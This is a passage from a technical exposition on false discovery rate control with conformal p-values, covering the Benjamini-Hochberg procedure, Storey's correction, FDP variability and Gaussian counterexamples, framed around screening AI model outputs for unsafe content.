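BH makes more flags when p-values are smaller. Under PRDS, loosening the condition from p_i ≤ c_r to p_i ≤ c_{r+1} therefore can't make R ≥ r + 1 more likely. If we loosen the condition in the subtracted probability, we subtract the same amount or less, and the sum can only grow. Each subtracted probability now cancels the first probability in the next term. Only P(R ≥ 1 | p_i ≤ c₁) is left, which is at most 1. (If a conformal p-value can't be as low as c_r, that term is zero and the sum starts later.)

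Each safe output thus contributes at most α/m to the false discovery rate, and the m₀ safe outputs together contribute at most m₀α/m = π₀α. This is the same bound as for independent p-values, so the evaluator doesn't have to lower α to allow for the shared calibration set.

### A martingale proof that needs only exchangeability

Mary and Roquain reach the same bound without PRDS, using a martingale that Weinstein, Barber and Candès had already applied to a different problem in 2017. For a score cutoff t, let C be the number of calibration outputs that score at least t, R the number of new outputs that do, and V the number of safe ones among those R. BH on conformal p-values flags every new output that scores at least t, for the lowest t at which

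(m/(n + 1)) × (1 + C)/R ≤ α

This is the rule from *Conformal Alignment*, applied to a calibration set of safe outputs. At that cutoff, (1 + C)/R is at most α(n + 1)/m, so

FDP = V/R = V/(1 + C) × (1 + C)/R ≤ V/(1 + C) × α(n + 1)/m

We still need to show that V/(1 + C) is at most m₀/(n + 1) on average. When the cutoff is below all the scores, V = m₀ and C = n, so the ratio starts at m₀/(n + 1). As the cutoff rises, calibration outputs and safe new outputs fall below it one at a time. Because these outputs are exchangeable, each one still above the cutoff is equally likely to fall below it next.

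Suppose three calibration outputs and two safe new outputs remain, so the ratio is 2/(1 + 3) = 1/2. With probability 3/5 a calibration output drops out and the ratio rises to 2/3. With probability 2/5 a safe new output drops out and the ratio falls to 1/4. The average is 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/2, the same as before. The same calculation works for any numbers until no calibration outputs are left, after which the ratio can only fall. Since the stopping rule uses only what has happened so far, it can't raise the average above its starting value of m₀/(n + 1), and the FDR is at most m₀/(n + 1) × α(n + 1)/m = π₀α.

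This argument does not require the safe outputs to be independent of one another. Mary and Roquain assume that the calibration scores and the safe new scores are jointly exchangeable, and that together they are independent of the unsafe scores. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) shows that the conformal p-values are still PRDS under a weaker assumption, that the calibration scores and the safe new scores are exchangeable given the unsafe scores. This conditional exchangeability can therefore replace the independence assumption in the theorem of Bates and colleagues.

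Suppose a judge is harsher in some sessions than others, and each session shifts all its scores by the same random amount. If the evaluator scores the calibration outputs and the new outputs in the same session, all the scores depend on one another, including the safe scores on the unsafe ones. But the condition of Marandon and colleagues still holds, and the shift doesn't change the ranks. If the evaluator reuses calibration scores from an earlier session, the condition fails.

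The safe outputs and the calibration set must be jointly exchangeable. A valid p-value requires only that each safe output on its own be exchangeable with the calibration set. Outputs from two rewordings of one prompt may each meet this weaker condition and still have nearly identical scores. Swapping one of them with an unrelated calibration output would then change the joint distribution, so prompt clusters can violate joint exchangeability even when every p-value is valid.

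Marandon and colleagues prove their FDR bound without a martingale, by considering one safe output at a time. This gives an exact formula for the FDR, which falls below π₀α only because of rounding. Conformal p-values come in steps of 1/(n + 1), so BH in effect rounds its cutoff down to the nearest step. With 10,000 outputs, 999 calibration outputs and α = 0.1, the cutoff for 150 flags is 0.0015, but no p-value lies between 0.001 and 0.002, so it has the same effect as a cutoff of 0.001. If α(n + 1)/m is a whole number, there is no rounding and the FDR is exactly π₀α.

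Exchangeability also lets the evaluator adapt the score to the outputs under test instead of fixing the judge in advance, as long as the training treats calibration outputs and new outputs alike. AdaDetect, a method from Marandon and colleagues, sets aside some of the safe reference outputs and trains a classifier to distinguish them from a mixture of the other reference outputs and the new ones. Only the mixture contains unsafe outputs, so a good classifier gives unsafe outputs high scores. The reference outputs in the mixture serve as the calibration set.

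This freedom has limits. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) compares new prompts with benign ones to find malicious prompts, and uses the data to choose a separate scoring model for each new prompt. BH on the resulting p-values can exceed its FDR target, so the paper uses e-values instead.

### Fisher's combination test fails

An evaluator may want to know whether a batch contains any unsafe outputs, without identifying them. Fisher's combination test, a standard method for this, assumes independent p-values. It adds up −2 log p over all m outputs and compares the total with a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom.

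With conformal p-values, it raises far too many false alarms. Suppose there are γ new outputs per calibration output, all of them safe. Bates and colleagues show that, as the calibration set grows, the error of a test with a nominal level of 5% approaches

1 − Φ(1.645/√(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For some values of γ this gives:

| New outputs per calibration output | Probability of a false alarm |
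|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 20.5% |
| 10 | 31.0% |

As γ grows, the error approaches 50%. Collecting more calibration outputs doesn't help if the number of new outputs grows at the same rate.

The small correlation of 1/(n + 2) between p-values multiplies the variance of Fisher's total by about 1 + γ. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all m terms shift in the same direction, and the shifts add up. BH is less affected because, when many safe outputs get small p-values at once, the total number of flags grows along with the number of wrong ones, and the FDP, the fraction of flags that are wrong, can't exceed 1.

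Fisher's test can be corrected because the size of the correlation is known. Bates and colleagues keep the expected total at 2m but allow for a spread √(1 + γ) times as large, where γ is the ratio of new outputs to calibration outputs. With 1,000 calibration outputs and 3,000 new ones, γ is 3 and the spread doubles, so the total must reach about 6,360 instead of about 6,180 for the test to raise an alarm.

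Another option is the Simes test, which raises an alarm whenever BH would flag at least one output. Under PRDS, its probability of a false alarm is at most α. Magnani and colleagues note that it works well when there are a few strong signals, while Fisher's test is better suited to many weak ones.

### Storey's correction survives

BH holds the FDR at π₀α, so it is stricter than necessary when many outputs are unsafe. Storey's correction estimates π₀ from the p-values and runs BH at the level α/π̂₀, where

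π̂₀ = (1 + number of p-values of at least λ) / (m(1 − λ))

and λ is a number the evaluator chooses in advance, such as 0.5. The idea is that unsafe outputs rarely have large p-values, while about a fraction 1 − λ of the safe ones have p-values above λ. If 2,600 of 10,000 p-values are at least 0.5, π̂₀ is 2,601/5,000, or about 0.52, and an evaluator with a target of 0.1 can run BH at 0.19.

Under PRDS in general, BH with an estimated π₀ can far exceed its target FDR. Suppose all 10,000 outputs are safe and all their p-values are identical, which is an extreme case of PRDS. Half the time, the common p-value is below λ = 0.5. Then no p-values are above λ, so π̂₀ is 1/5,000, and BH runs at a level of 500 and flags everything. The FDR is therefore 50%, with a target of 10%. Plain BH would flag everything only when the common p-value was at most 0.1, so its FDR would be 10%.

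Bates and colleagues prove that the correction does keep the FDR at or below α for conformal p-values, if λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1). Let A be the number of p-values of at least λ. With PRDS and the fact that no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), they show that the FDR is at most the sum, over all safe outputs i, of

α(1 − λ) × E[1/(1 + A) | p_i = 1/(n + 1)]

The bound would be large if a very small p-value for one safe output meant that all the other p-values were small too, because A would then be small. This happens when the p-values are identical. But with a shared calibration set, p_i = 1/(n + 1) means only that output i outscored the whole calibration set, which shifts any other p-value by at most one step.

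Given the pooled list of scores and p_i = 1/(n + 1), each of the other m₀ − 1 safe outputs independently has a p-value of at least λ with some probability q. A standard inequality for the binomial distribution bounds the expected value of 1/(1 + A) by 1/(m₀q). The average of 1/q over all possible lists is exactly 1/(1 − λ). Each safe output therefore contributes at most α/m₀, and the m₀ contributions add up to at most α.

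Marandon and colleagues extend the result to exchangeable scores. They also ran a simulation with 100 tests, 90 true nulls and a target false discovery rate of 0.2, in which all the scores, including those of 1,000 calibration cases, shared a random shift. When they applied Storey's correction to p-values computed from the known null distribution, the false discovery rate substantially exceeded the target at high correlations. With conformal p-values, the rate stayed within the target at every correlation and the procedure had more power, because adding the same shift to every score doesn't change their ranks.

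Bates and colleagues tested Storey's correction with conformal p-values on seven real data sets, with 10% outliers in each test set and a target FDR of 0.2. Averaged over many calibration sets, the FDR ranged from 0.025 to 0.202 across the data sets. On the credit card fraud data it was 0.191, slightly above the limit of 0.18 under plain BH, and the method detected 68% of the frauds.

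## What an average guarantee says about one screening run

Every guarantee so far limits the FDR, which is an average over calibration sets and batches of outputs. An evaluator usually has one calibration set and one batch, and wants to know how many of the flags in that batch are wrong. The evaluator can't work this out from an FDR of 10%, because a procedure has that FDR if 10% of its flags are wrong in every run, but also if it makes no wrong flags in nine runs out of ten and only wrong flags in the tenth.

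### How correlation produces bad runs

In the earlier batch of identical safe outputs that breaks Storey's correction, all the p-values equal the same number p. The highest BH cutoff is α, so BH flags every output if p is at most α and none otherwise. If p is uniformly distributed, the FDP is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise, so the FDR is exactly α.

With independent p-values, the FDR of an all-safe batch would also be α, and BH would raise a false alarm just as often, but it would usually flag only a few outputs. For 10,000 outputs and α = 0.1, 81% of the runs with any flags would have only one, whereas with identical outputs every such run flags all 10,000.

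The same thing happens when some outputs are unsafe. Take 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe and have p-values close to 0, and let α be 0.1. Divide the 9,000 safe outputs into groups of identical outputs, with the groups independent of one another. If the safe p-values are uniform, the FDR is π₀α = 9% whatever the size of the groups, but the FDP behaves very differently:

| Safe outputs | FDR | Runs with no wrong flags | Runs with an FDP above 20% |
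|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 independent outputs | 9% | almost none | almost none |
| 90 groups of 100 | 9% | 37% | 11% |
| 9 groups of 1,000 | 9% | 83% | 17% |
| 1 group of 9,000 | 9% | 90% | 10% |

In the top row, the FDP is between 7% and 11% in nearly all runs. In the third row it is either 0 or at least 50%, and in the bottom row it is either 0 or 90%.

The FDR still limits how often a run can have a high FDP. By Markov's inequality, the FDP reaches c with probability at most FDR/c, so with an FDR of 9%, at least half the flags are wrong in at most 18% of runs. The nine groups of 1,000 come close to this limit, at 17%. An evaluator who knows nothing about the dependence and wants the FDP to reach 20% in at most 5% of runs would have to run BH at α = 0.01. Other procedures limit the probability of a high FDP directly. Hemerik calls this false discovery exceedance control and notes that it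 is less conservative than controlling the familywise error rate.

Biological data show the same pattern. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) shuffled the labels in real data sets so that every finding had to be false. In one experiment, they used BH at 5% to compare about 65 metabolites between two random groups, and repeated this 10,000 times. About 96% of the data sets gave no findings, which is consistent with the guarantee. In some of the others, BH reported differences in as many as 85% of the metabolites. When tests are correlated, a long list of findings can be entirely false, although people tend to assume it can't.

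Not every correlation has this effect. In *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, Kluger and Owen (2021) simulated 22,283 tests with 10% false nulls and α = 0.1. When the tests were in blocks of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 within blocks and none between them, the FDP was usually close to the target. When the correlations came from gene data on muscular dystrophy, the FDR was still below 10%, but the FDP was sometimes far higher. Even the average FDP among runs with at least one discovery stayed below 10%, so checking that average wouldn't have revealed the runs with a high FDP.

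In the gene data, three hidden factors each influenced many tests. The variance of the FDP between different values of these factors was about 325 times the variance among runs with the same values. Separate blocks are harmless only if there are many of them, as the table above also shows, because bad luck in one then tends to cancel good luck in another. The bursts of false discoveries were worst when few nulls were false, as is usual when screening a mostly safe model.

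Even a weak correlation matters if all the tests share it. Delattre and Roquain (2010), in *On the false discovery proportion convergence under Gaussian equi-correlation*, studied normally distributed test statistics with the same small correlation ρ between every pair. For m tests, the typical distance between the FDP and the FDR shrinks like 1/√m under independence, but only like 1/√min(m, 1/ρ) in their model. With ρ = 0.001, going from 1,000 tests to 10,000 therefore does little to stabilise the FDP. The distribution of the FDP is already drastically skewed at a correlation of 0.1, according to *New procedures controlling the false discovery proportion via Romano-Wolf's heuristic* (2013).

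### The luck of the calibration set

A shared calibration set also affects every test. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, describe its effect exactly for safe outputs whose scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores and have no ties. The p-values are distributed like draws from an urn that starts with n + 1 balls, one for each possible p-value. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same value, so values that have already come up become more likely to come up again. If the scores are also independent draws from one distribution, the p-values are independent once the calibration set is fixed, so all the dependence comes from the random draw of that set.

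How much luck is involved? Consider a rule that flags every output with a p-value of at most t, and let ℓ be t(n + 1) rounded down. The rule flags an output if it outscores the ℓth highest calibration score. Given the calibration set, its false positive rate is therefore the share of all safe outputs that would score above that point. This share has the same distribution as the ℓth smallest of n independent uniform random numbers, which is a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ. Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most t, but individual calibration sets can do much worse:

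| Calibration outputs | Threshold t | False positive rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate exceeds 1.5t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | Beta(10, 91) | 0.030 | 5.5% |
| 1,600 | 0.1 | Beta(160, 1,441) | 0.0075 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | Beta(1, 100) | 0.0098 | 22% |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | Beta(16, 1,585) | 0.0025 | 3.3% |

Bates and colleagues point out that the relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(nt). It therefore depends on the number of calibration outputs above the cutoff, which can be very small when screening for rare failures. To flag 100 of 10,000 outputs at α = 0.1, BH uses a cutoff of 0.001. With 999 calibration outputs, ℓ is 1, so the false positive rate depends on a single calibration score. It averages 0.001 but exceeds 0.002 for 13.5% of calibration sets. Among 9,900 safe outputs, a rate of 0.001 gives an expected 10 wrong flags, and a rate above 0.002 gives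 more than about 20. Alongside 90 correct flags, 10 wrong ones make an FDP of 10%, and 20 make it 18%.

Screening more outputs doesn't help. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, calculate how much the share of safe outputs with p-values of at most t varies. If t is a multiple of 1/(n + 1), the variance for m safe outputs is

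t(1 − t) × [1/m + (1 − 1/m)/(n + 2)]

The first term in the brackets vanishes as m grows, but the second approaches 1/(n + 2). An evaluator who reuses the calibration set for later batches carries over the same sampling error, so it doesn't average out over time.

### Calibration-conditional p-values

Ordinary conformal p-values are valid only on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues adjust them to protect against an unlucky calibration set. The evaluator chooses an allowed failure probability δ, such as 10%. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the adjusted p-values are valid at every threshold.

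The adjustment uses the same uniform random numbers as the Beta law. For a given calibration set, the false positive rate at the threshold i/(n + 1) behaves like the ith smallest of n uniform numbers. The adjustment sets limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ b_n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ith smallest number is at most b_i for every i. It then replaces each p-value of i/(n + 1) with b_i. The new p-values are valid whenever all the numbers are within their limits.

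Many sets of limits would work, but BH needs small p-values to stay small. A standard bound, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, adds the same amount to every p-value, which does the most damage to the small ones. Bates and colleagues instead use a generalisation of the Simes inequality, which gives

b_i = 1 − (δ × A_i)^(1/k)

Here k is n/2, and A_i is the product of the k whole numbers counting down from n + 1 − i, divided by the product of the k whole numbers counting down from n. For i = 1 the two products are equal, so b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n), which is roughly 2 log(1/δ)/n.

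With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes 0.0377. The smallest possible p-value grows by a larger factor, from 0.001 to 0.0046. With these adjusted p-values, BH needs at least about 4,600 calibration outputs, instead of 999, to flag 100 of 10,000 outputs at α = 0.1. The Simes limits are looser than necessary for larger p-values, so Bates and colleagues also offer a version that uses tighter limits there and uses simulation to keep the total failure probability at δ.

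Given the calibration set, the adjusted p-values of independent outputs are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the evaluator can therefore use them in any procedure for independent p-values, including Fisher's combination test. BH then has an FDR of at most α for that calibration set. That FDR is still an average over batches. The proof also requires the calibration outputs to be independent draws, not merely exchangeable.

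Bates and colleagues tested the method by simulating 100 practitioners, each with their own 1,000 calibration cases and 100 test sets of 1,000 cases, 10% of them outliers. They computed a separate FDR for each practitioner. With ordinary p-values and a target of 10%, the average FDR was within the target, but fewer than 90% of practitioners had an FDR within it. The adjusted p-values kept the FDR within the target for at least 90% of practitioners, which ordinary p-values did only with very large calibration sets.

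They made the same comparison in their real-data experiments with Storey's correction, where the target was 20%, using the simulation-based adjustment and at most 2,000 calibration cases. The table shows the FDR that 90% of calibration sets stayed within, and the average share of outliers found:

| Data set | FDR, ordinary | FDR, adjusted | Outliers found, ordinary | Outliers found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
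| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98% | 98% |
| Network intrusions (KDDCup99) | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75% | 68% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 68% | 61% |
| Handwritten digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 42% | 10% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 18% | 6% |

The adjustment removes almost no discoveries when outliers are easy to recognise, because their p-values are small enough to remain significant, but it removes most discoveries when outliers are hard to recognise. A safety evaluator with a mediocre judge would probably gain more from improving the judge than from making this adjustment.

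### Bounding the FDP at every threshold

Song and colleagues bound the FDP itself instead of its average. For every threshold t, their method gives an upper limit on the share of wrong flags among the outputs with p-values of at most t. With probability at least 1 − δ, all these limits hold at once.

The evaluator can count the flags at each threshold, so only the number of wrong ones needs a bound. The urn model makes this possible, because the joint distribution of the safe outputs' p-values depends only on how many outputs there are, and a computer can draw from it without knowing anything about the judge. The method works as follows:

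1. Draw n + m uniform random numbers, treat n of them as calibration scores and m as new scores, and compute the m p-values.
2. Record the share F(t) of these p-values that are at or below each t.
3. Find the largest value of (F(t) − t)/√(t(1 − t)) for t between 0.01 and 0.99. This measures how far the curve rises above its expected value.
4. Repeat many times and take a value T that a new curve will exceed with probability at most δ.
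5. Set G(t) = t + T√(t(1 − t)). At threshold t, at most mG(t) flags are wrong, so the FDP is at most mG(t) divided by the number of flags.

The simulation treats all m outputs as safe. If some are unsafe, there are fewer safe ones to flag by mistake, so the limit still holds.

Suppose G(0.01) is 0.016 and 500 of 10,000 outputs have p-values of at most 0.01. At most 160 of the 500 flags are wrong (0.016 × 10,000), so the FDP is at most 32%. The evaluator can sometimes lower such a limit by using the result from a stricter threshold. If the stricter threshold gives 300 flags with at most 30 wrong, and a looser one adds only 10 flags, at most 40 of the 310 are wrong. The evaluator can also lower the limit by using the number of large p-values to bound how many outputs are safe.

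The square root in step 3 keeps the limit low at small thresholds, where evaluators need it most. Gazin and colleagues had earlier used the DKW inequality to derive a limit that adds a constant to t. With 1,000 calibration outputs, 1,000 new ones and δ = 0.1, the constant is about 0.062. That limit allows for 62 wrong flags even at the strictest threshold, so without refinements the evaluator would need more than 300 flags to show that the FDP is below 20%. The new bound was tighter in all the outlier-detection settings that Song and colleagues tried. But below t = 0.01, the version described here uses the value at 0.01. An evaluator who expects to flag at 0.001 should start step 3 at a lower threshold, and must choose that threshold before looking at the p-values.

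Because the limits hold simultaneously, the evaluator can look at all of them before choosing a threshold, which BH doesn't allow. Song and colleagues simulated an analyst who wanted to select at least 5% of the candidates in a drug-discovery data set. The analyst ran BH at α = 0.05 and raised α by 0.05 until the list was long enough. The final α was lower than the true FDP, while the new bound stayed above it. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* also uses e-values to allow a later choice of α, but its guarantee again holds only on average.

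In a simulated outlier search with 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 test cases and δ = 0.1, the limits held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs. In the drug-discovery data they held in 92 of 100, close to the intended 90%. The second experiment used conformal selection, so the method can also limit the share of unsafe outputs among those an evaluator certifies for release. Song and colleagues acknowledge that covering every threshold makes the limit loose at any single threshold, including the BH threshold.

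Limits at several thresholds also help when the wrong flags in a list are concentrated among those with the weakest evidence. Suppose 10 of 100 flags are wrong and all 10 are among the 20 with the largest p-values. The FDP is 10%, but half of those 20 flags are wrong. *Beyond Validity* (2026) discusses a separate error rate, the boundary FDR, which is the probability that the flag with the weakest evidence is wrong. One method for controlling it with conformal p-values lowers the target from α to α − m/(n + 1). With m = 10,000 outputs and α = 0.1, this method can't flag anything unless the calibration set size, n, is at least 100,000.

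The bound of Song and colleagues assumes that the calibration scores and the scores of the safe new outputs are exchangeable and have no ties. It assumes nothing about the unsafe outputs, whose scores can depend on the safe ones in any way. But the bound is more sensitive than BH to correlation among the safe outputs. For example, the 9,000 identical safe outputs in the earlier batch aren't jointly exchangeable with a set of unrelated calibration outputs. When the threshold reaches the p-value shared by the identical outputs, all 9,000 become wrong flags at once, whereas the simulated curves rise gradually. With 999 calibration outputs and δ = 0.1, the bound would be too low at some threshold in more than 80% of runs, while the FDR of BH would still be about 9%.

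## Benjamini-Hochberg when dependence is not positive

The FDR of BH stayed at about 9% even when 9,000 safe outputs were identical, because identical outputs are an extreme case of positive dependence. Other kinds of dependence can push the FDR above its target. For example, a judge that scores outputs by comparing them with one another makes one output look safer whenever it makes another look less safe.

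### The Benjamini-Yekutieli bound

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the FDR of BH is at most π₀αH_m under arbitrary dependence, where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The p-values must each be valid, but their joint distribution can be anything.

The sum H_m comes from bounding how much each safe output adds to the expected FDP. Suppose a safe output's p-value is uniformly distributed. The BH cutoffs divide the range from 0 to α into m intervals of width α/m, and the p-value falls in each with probability α/m. If it falls in the jth interval, BH can flag the output only if BH flags at least j outputs in total, so the output adds at most 1/j to the FDP. Its expected contribution is therefore at most (α/m)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), and the m₀ safe outputs together contribute at most π₀αH_m.

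The FDR reaches this bound if BH makes exactly j flags whenever a safe p-value falls in the jth interval. With two safe outputs and α = 0.1, this happens under the following distribution:

| Probability | p-values | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | One below 0.05, the other above 0.1 | 1 |
| 5% | Both between 0.05 and 0.1 | 2 |
| 85% | Both above 0.1 | 0 |

Each p-value is below 0.05 with probability 5% and below 0.1 with probability 10%, so both are valid. But BH wrongly flags at least one output in 15% of runs, which is α(1 + 1/2). The same construction with 10,000 safe outputs gives one wrong flag in 10% of runs, two in 5%, three in 3.3% and so on, so 98% of runs have at least one. In *False discovery rate control with compound p-values*, Barber and Samworth (2026) credit Guo and Rao with the 2008 construction that proved the bound can't be improved.

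An evaluator can restore the guarantee by running BH at α/H_m instead of α. The table shows what this costs for a 10% target. Its last column gives the smallest calibration set with which BH could flag 1% of the outputs, which would be 999 without the correction:

| Outputs | H_m | BH level | Smallest calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.0193 | 5,187 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.0134 | 7,485 |
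| 10,000 | 9.8 | 0.0102 | 9,787 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 0.0069 | 14,392 |

The logarithmic factor can also appear under positive dependence if the p-values are valid only on average. Suppose a fixed list of prompts covers medicine and cooking, and safe medical answers tend to get higher scores. If the calibration set mixes the two topics, the p-values are too small for medical answers and too large for cooking answers. Barber and Samworth call p-values that are valid on average over the true nulls compound p-values. If compound p-values are independent, the FDR of BH is at most 1.93α. But under PRDS, the form of positive dependence under which BH controls the FDR with ordinary p-values, the FDR can be as high as three eighths of αH_m, or about 3.7α for 10,000 outputs.

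### Limits under weak dependence

Other theorems assume weak dependence, in which correlations fade fast enough for averages over many tests to converge to the same limits as under independence. BH relies on one such average, the share of safe outputs with p-values of at most t. As m grows, this share approaches t, and the FDP settles near π₀α.

Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, point out that such results describe a limit for a fixed dependence structure. These results don't bound the FDR for a given number of tests.

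In the earlier example with groups of 100 identical safe outputs, the dependence is weak if the evaluator keeps adding new groups, and the FDP eventually settles. With 90 groups, though, the FDP still exceeded 20% in 11% of runs. To make it as stable as with 9,000 independent safe outputs, the evaluator would need 9,000 groups, or 900,000 safe outputs. If the evaluator instead expands the test by repeatedly rewording the same 90 prompts, the FDP never settles. One evaluation of 10,000 outputs could be an early stage of either process, so a theorem about the limit doesn't bound how far its FDP may be from the target.

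### Dobriban's counterexample

Statisticians have particularly studied test statistics that are jointly normal, or Gaussian. Suppose an evaluator wants to find the prompts on which an update changed a model's behaviour. For each prompt, the evaluator samples 200 answers from each version, averages each version's safety scores and divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error. The result is roughly normal with variance 1, and its mean is 0 if nothing changed. A one-sided test flags only increases, while a two-sided test flags changes in either direction.

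In one-sided tests, the p-values are PRDS if no true null has a negative correlation with any other test. Two-sided tests are harder to analyse because large positive and large negative statistics both give small p-values. If one statistic rises from 0 to 3, a positively correlated one may rise from −3 to 0, so the first p-value falls while the second rises.

For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that BH controls the FDR for two-sided Gaussian tests with any correlations. Simulations supported this, and Benjamini wrote in 2010 of "convincing simutheoretical evidence" for it. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, July 2026) disproved the conjecture. Dobriban had given OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro only the definition of BH and asked it to prove or disprove the claim. After about 90 minutes, the model produced a counterexample, a proof and code for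 the proof's numerical part, which Dobriban then checked.

In the counterexample, a single random number Z affects every test. It has a standard normal distribution and could stand for, say, how strict the judge happens to be in that run. Each statistic also has independent noise that brings its variance to 1. The signals, as statisticians call the false nulls, come in two strengths. With α = 0.01 and Z = 0, the BH cutoff is at about ±3.64:

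| Tests | Share of tests | Mean given Z | Beyond ±3.64 if Z = 0 | Beyond ±3.64 if Z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True nulls | 96% | 0.3Z | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Weaker signals | 1% | 2.4 − 0.3Z | 10% | 1% |
| Stronger signals | 3% | 4.4 − 0.72Z | 86% | 2% |

When Z is large, the nulls move away from zero while the signals move towards it. At Z = 3, nulls make up about 70% of the tests beyond ±3.64. BH's cutoff is stricter when there are few small p-values, which normally limits the proportion of false discoveries. Here the stricter cutoff increases that proportion, because the signals thin out faster than the nulls. Beyond ±5, nearly 80% of the tests are nulls.

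Dobriban proves that the FDR exceeds 0.0104 once the number of tests is large enough. For a fixed Z, the tests are independent, so as their number grows, the FDP approaches a value that depends only on Z. The proof divides the range of Z from −5 to 5 into 1,000 intervals and computes a lower bound on that value in each, rounding so that the bound is never too high. Weighting each bound by the probability of its interval and adding the results gives 0.010417.

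Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, worked out which values of Z cause the excess:

| Value of Z | Probability | Contribution to the FDR, 20,000 tests | Contribution in the limit | π₀α × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 93.6% | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0090 |
| 1.5 or more | 6.4% | 0.0024 | 0.0038 | 0.0006 |
| All | 100% | 0.0102 | 0.0116 | 0.0096 |

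BH is stricter than necessary in most runs, but in a few the proportion of false discoveries is high enough to push the average over all runs, the FDR, above the target level. In Dobriban's simulations, the FDR was clearly above the target with 20,000 tests, but not clearly above it with 5,000 or 10,000.

Even with only 200 tests, BH can control the FDR at one level and fail to control it at a stricter one. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) gives an example with 199 nulls that move slightly with a shared factor and one strong signal that moves against it. At α = 0.05, the FDR is just below α in both one-sided and two-sided tests. At α = 0.005, with the same means and correlations, it exceeds α by 1.1% in one-sided tests and 0.3% in two-sided tests.

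### How far the FDR can exceed its target

Dobriban's example exceeds α by only about 4% of α, or 16% by Sun's calculation of the limit, which leaves open whether the FDR always stays below some fixed multiple of α. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, shows that it doesn't. For every α between 0 and 1, there are Gaussian models in which the FDR comes as close as desired to these multiples of α:

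| α | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| 0.05 | 1.26 | 1.62 |
| 0.10 | 1.21 | 1.52 |
| 0.20 | 1.16 | 1.40 |

As α shrinks, the multiple grows without limit but very slowly, roughly like √log(1/α)/√π for one-sided tests and half that for two-sided tests. Lei's formula for one-sided tests gives a multiple of 2 at α ≈ 0.002 and 3 at about 10⁻⁸.

The one-sided construction again has nulls that move with a shared factor Z and signals that move against it. With α = 0.05, its FDP depends on Z as follows:

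| Z | FDP |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | 5% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 2.45 or more | 100% |

When Z is between 0 and 2.45, the FDP is αe^(Z²/2). Most of the signals are just strong enough for BH to find when Z is negative but too weak when Z is positive, so the cutoff then depends on a much smaller group of very strong signals. Lei spreads out their strengths so that, for each Z, the cutoff lands where Z inflates the tail of the nulls the most. Signal strengths are unlikely to be tuned this precisely in a real evaluation, so these multiples are better read as a warning about what correlation can do than as a forecast.

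In Lei's two-sided construction, every pair of statistics has a positive correlation. A very negative value of the shared variable Z shifts the null statistics below zero, where a two-sided test also flags them, and shifts the positive signals towards zero. An evaluator who runs two-sided tests therefore can't justify using Benjamini-Hochberg just because all the correlations are positive.

### Upper bounds for Gaussian tests

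In November 2026, Wei proved an upper bound for Gaussian tests that doesn't grow with the number of tests:

FDR ≤ u(1 + log(1/u))

Here u is eπ₀α for two-sided tests and 2eπ₀α for one-sided tests, where e ≈ 2.718, and the bound applies when u is below 1. Only the statistics of the true nulls have to be jointly Gaussian, and the statistics of the false nulls can depend on them in any way.

The proof first shows that, for two-sided tests, BH run at level t on the m₀ true nulls alone would flag anything with probability at most et. The Benjamini-Yekutieli argument adds up a separate bound for each cutoff, so its total grows with m. Wei instead divides the share of nulls with p-values below a cutoff by the cutoff itself, and averages this ratio over a range of cutoffs. The average has an expected value of 1, and the probability that it reaches h for at least one range is at most 1/h. BH flags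 something only if the ratio reaches 1/t at some cutoff. The average over the range up to e times that cutoff is then at least 1/(et), which happens with probability at most et.

The second step, which Su introduced in 2018, brings in the signals. Suppose BH makes R flags and V of them are wrong. Then V true nulls have p-values of at most αR/m. If BH ran on the true nulls alone at level t, its cutoff for V flags would be tV/m₀, and this equals αR/m when t = π₀α × R/V. Since V/R is the FDP, an FDP of x or more means that BH on the nulls alone would have flagged something at level π₀α/x. The chance of that is at most eπ₀α/x, or u/x. Averaging over x gives

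FDR = ∫₀¹ P(FDP ≥ x) dx ≤ ∫₀¹ min(1, u/x) dx = u + u log(1/u)

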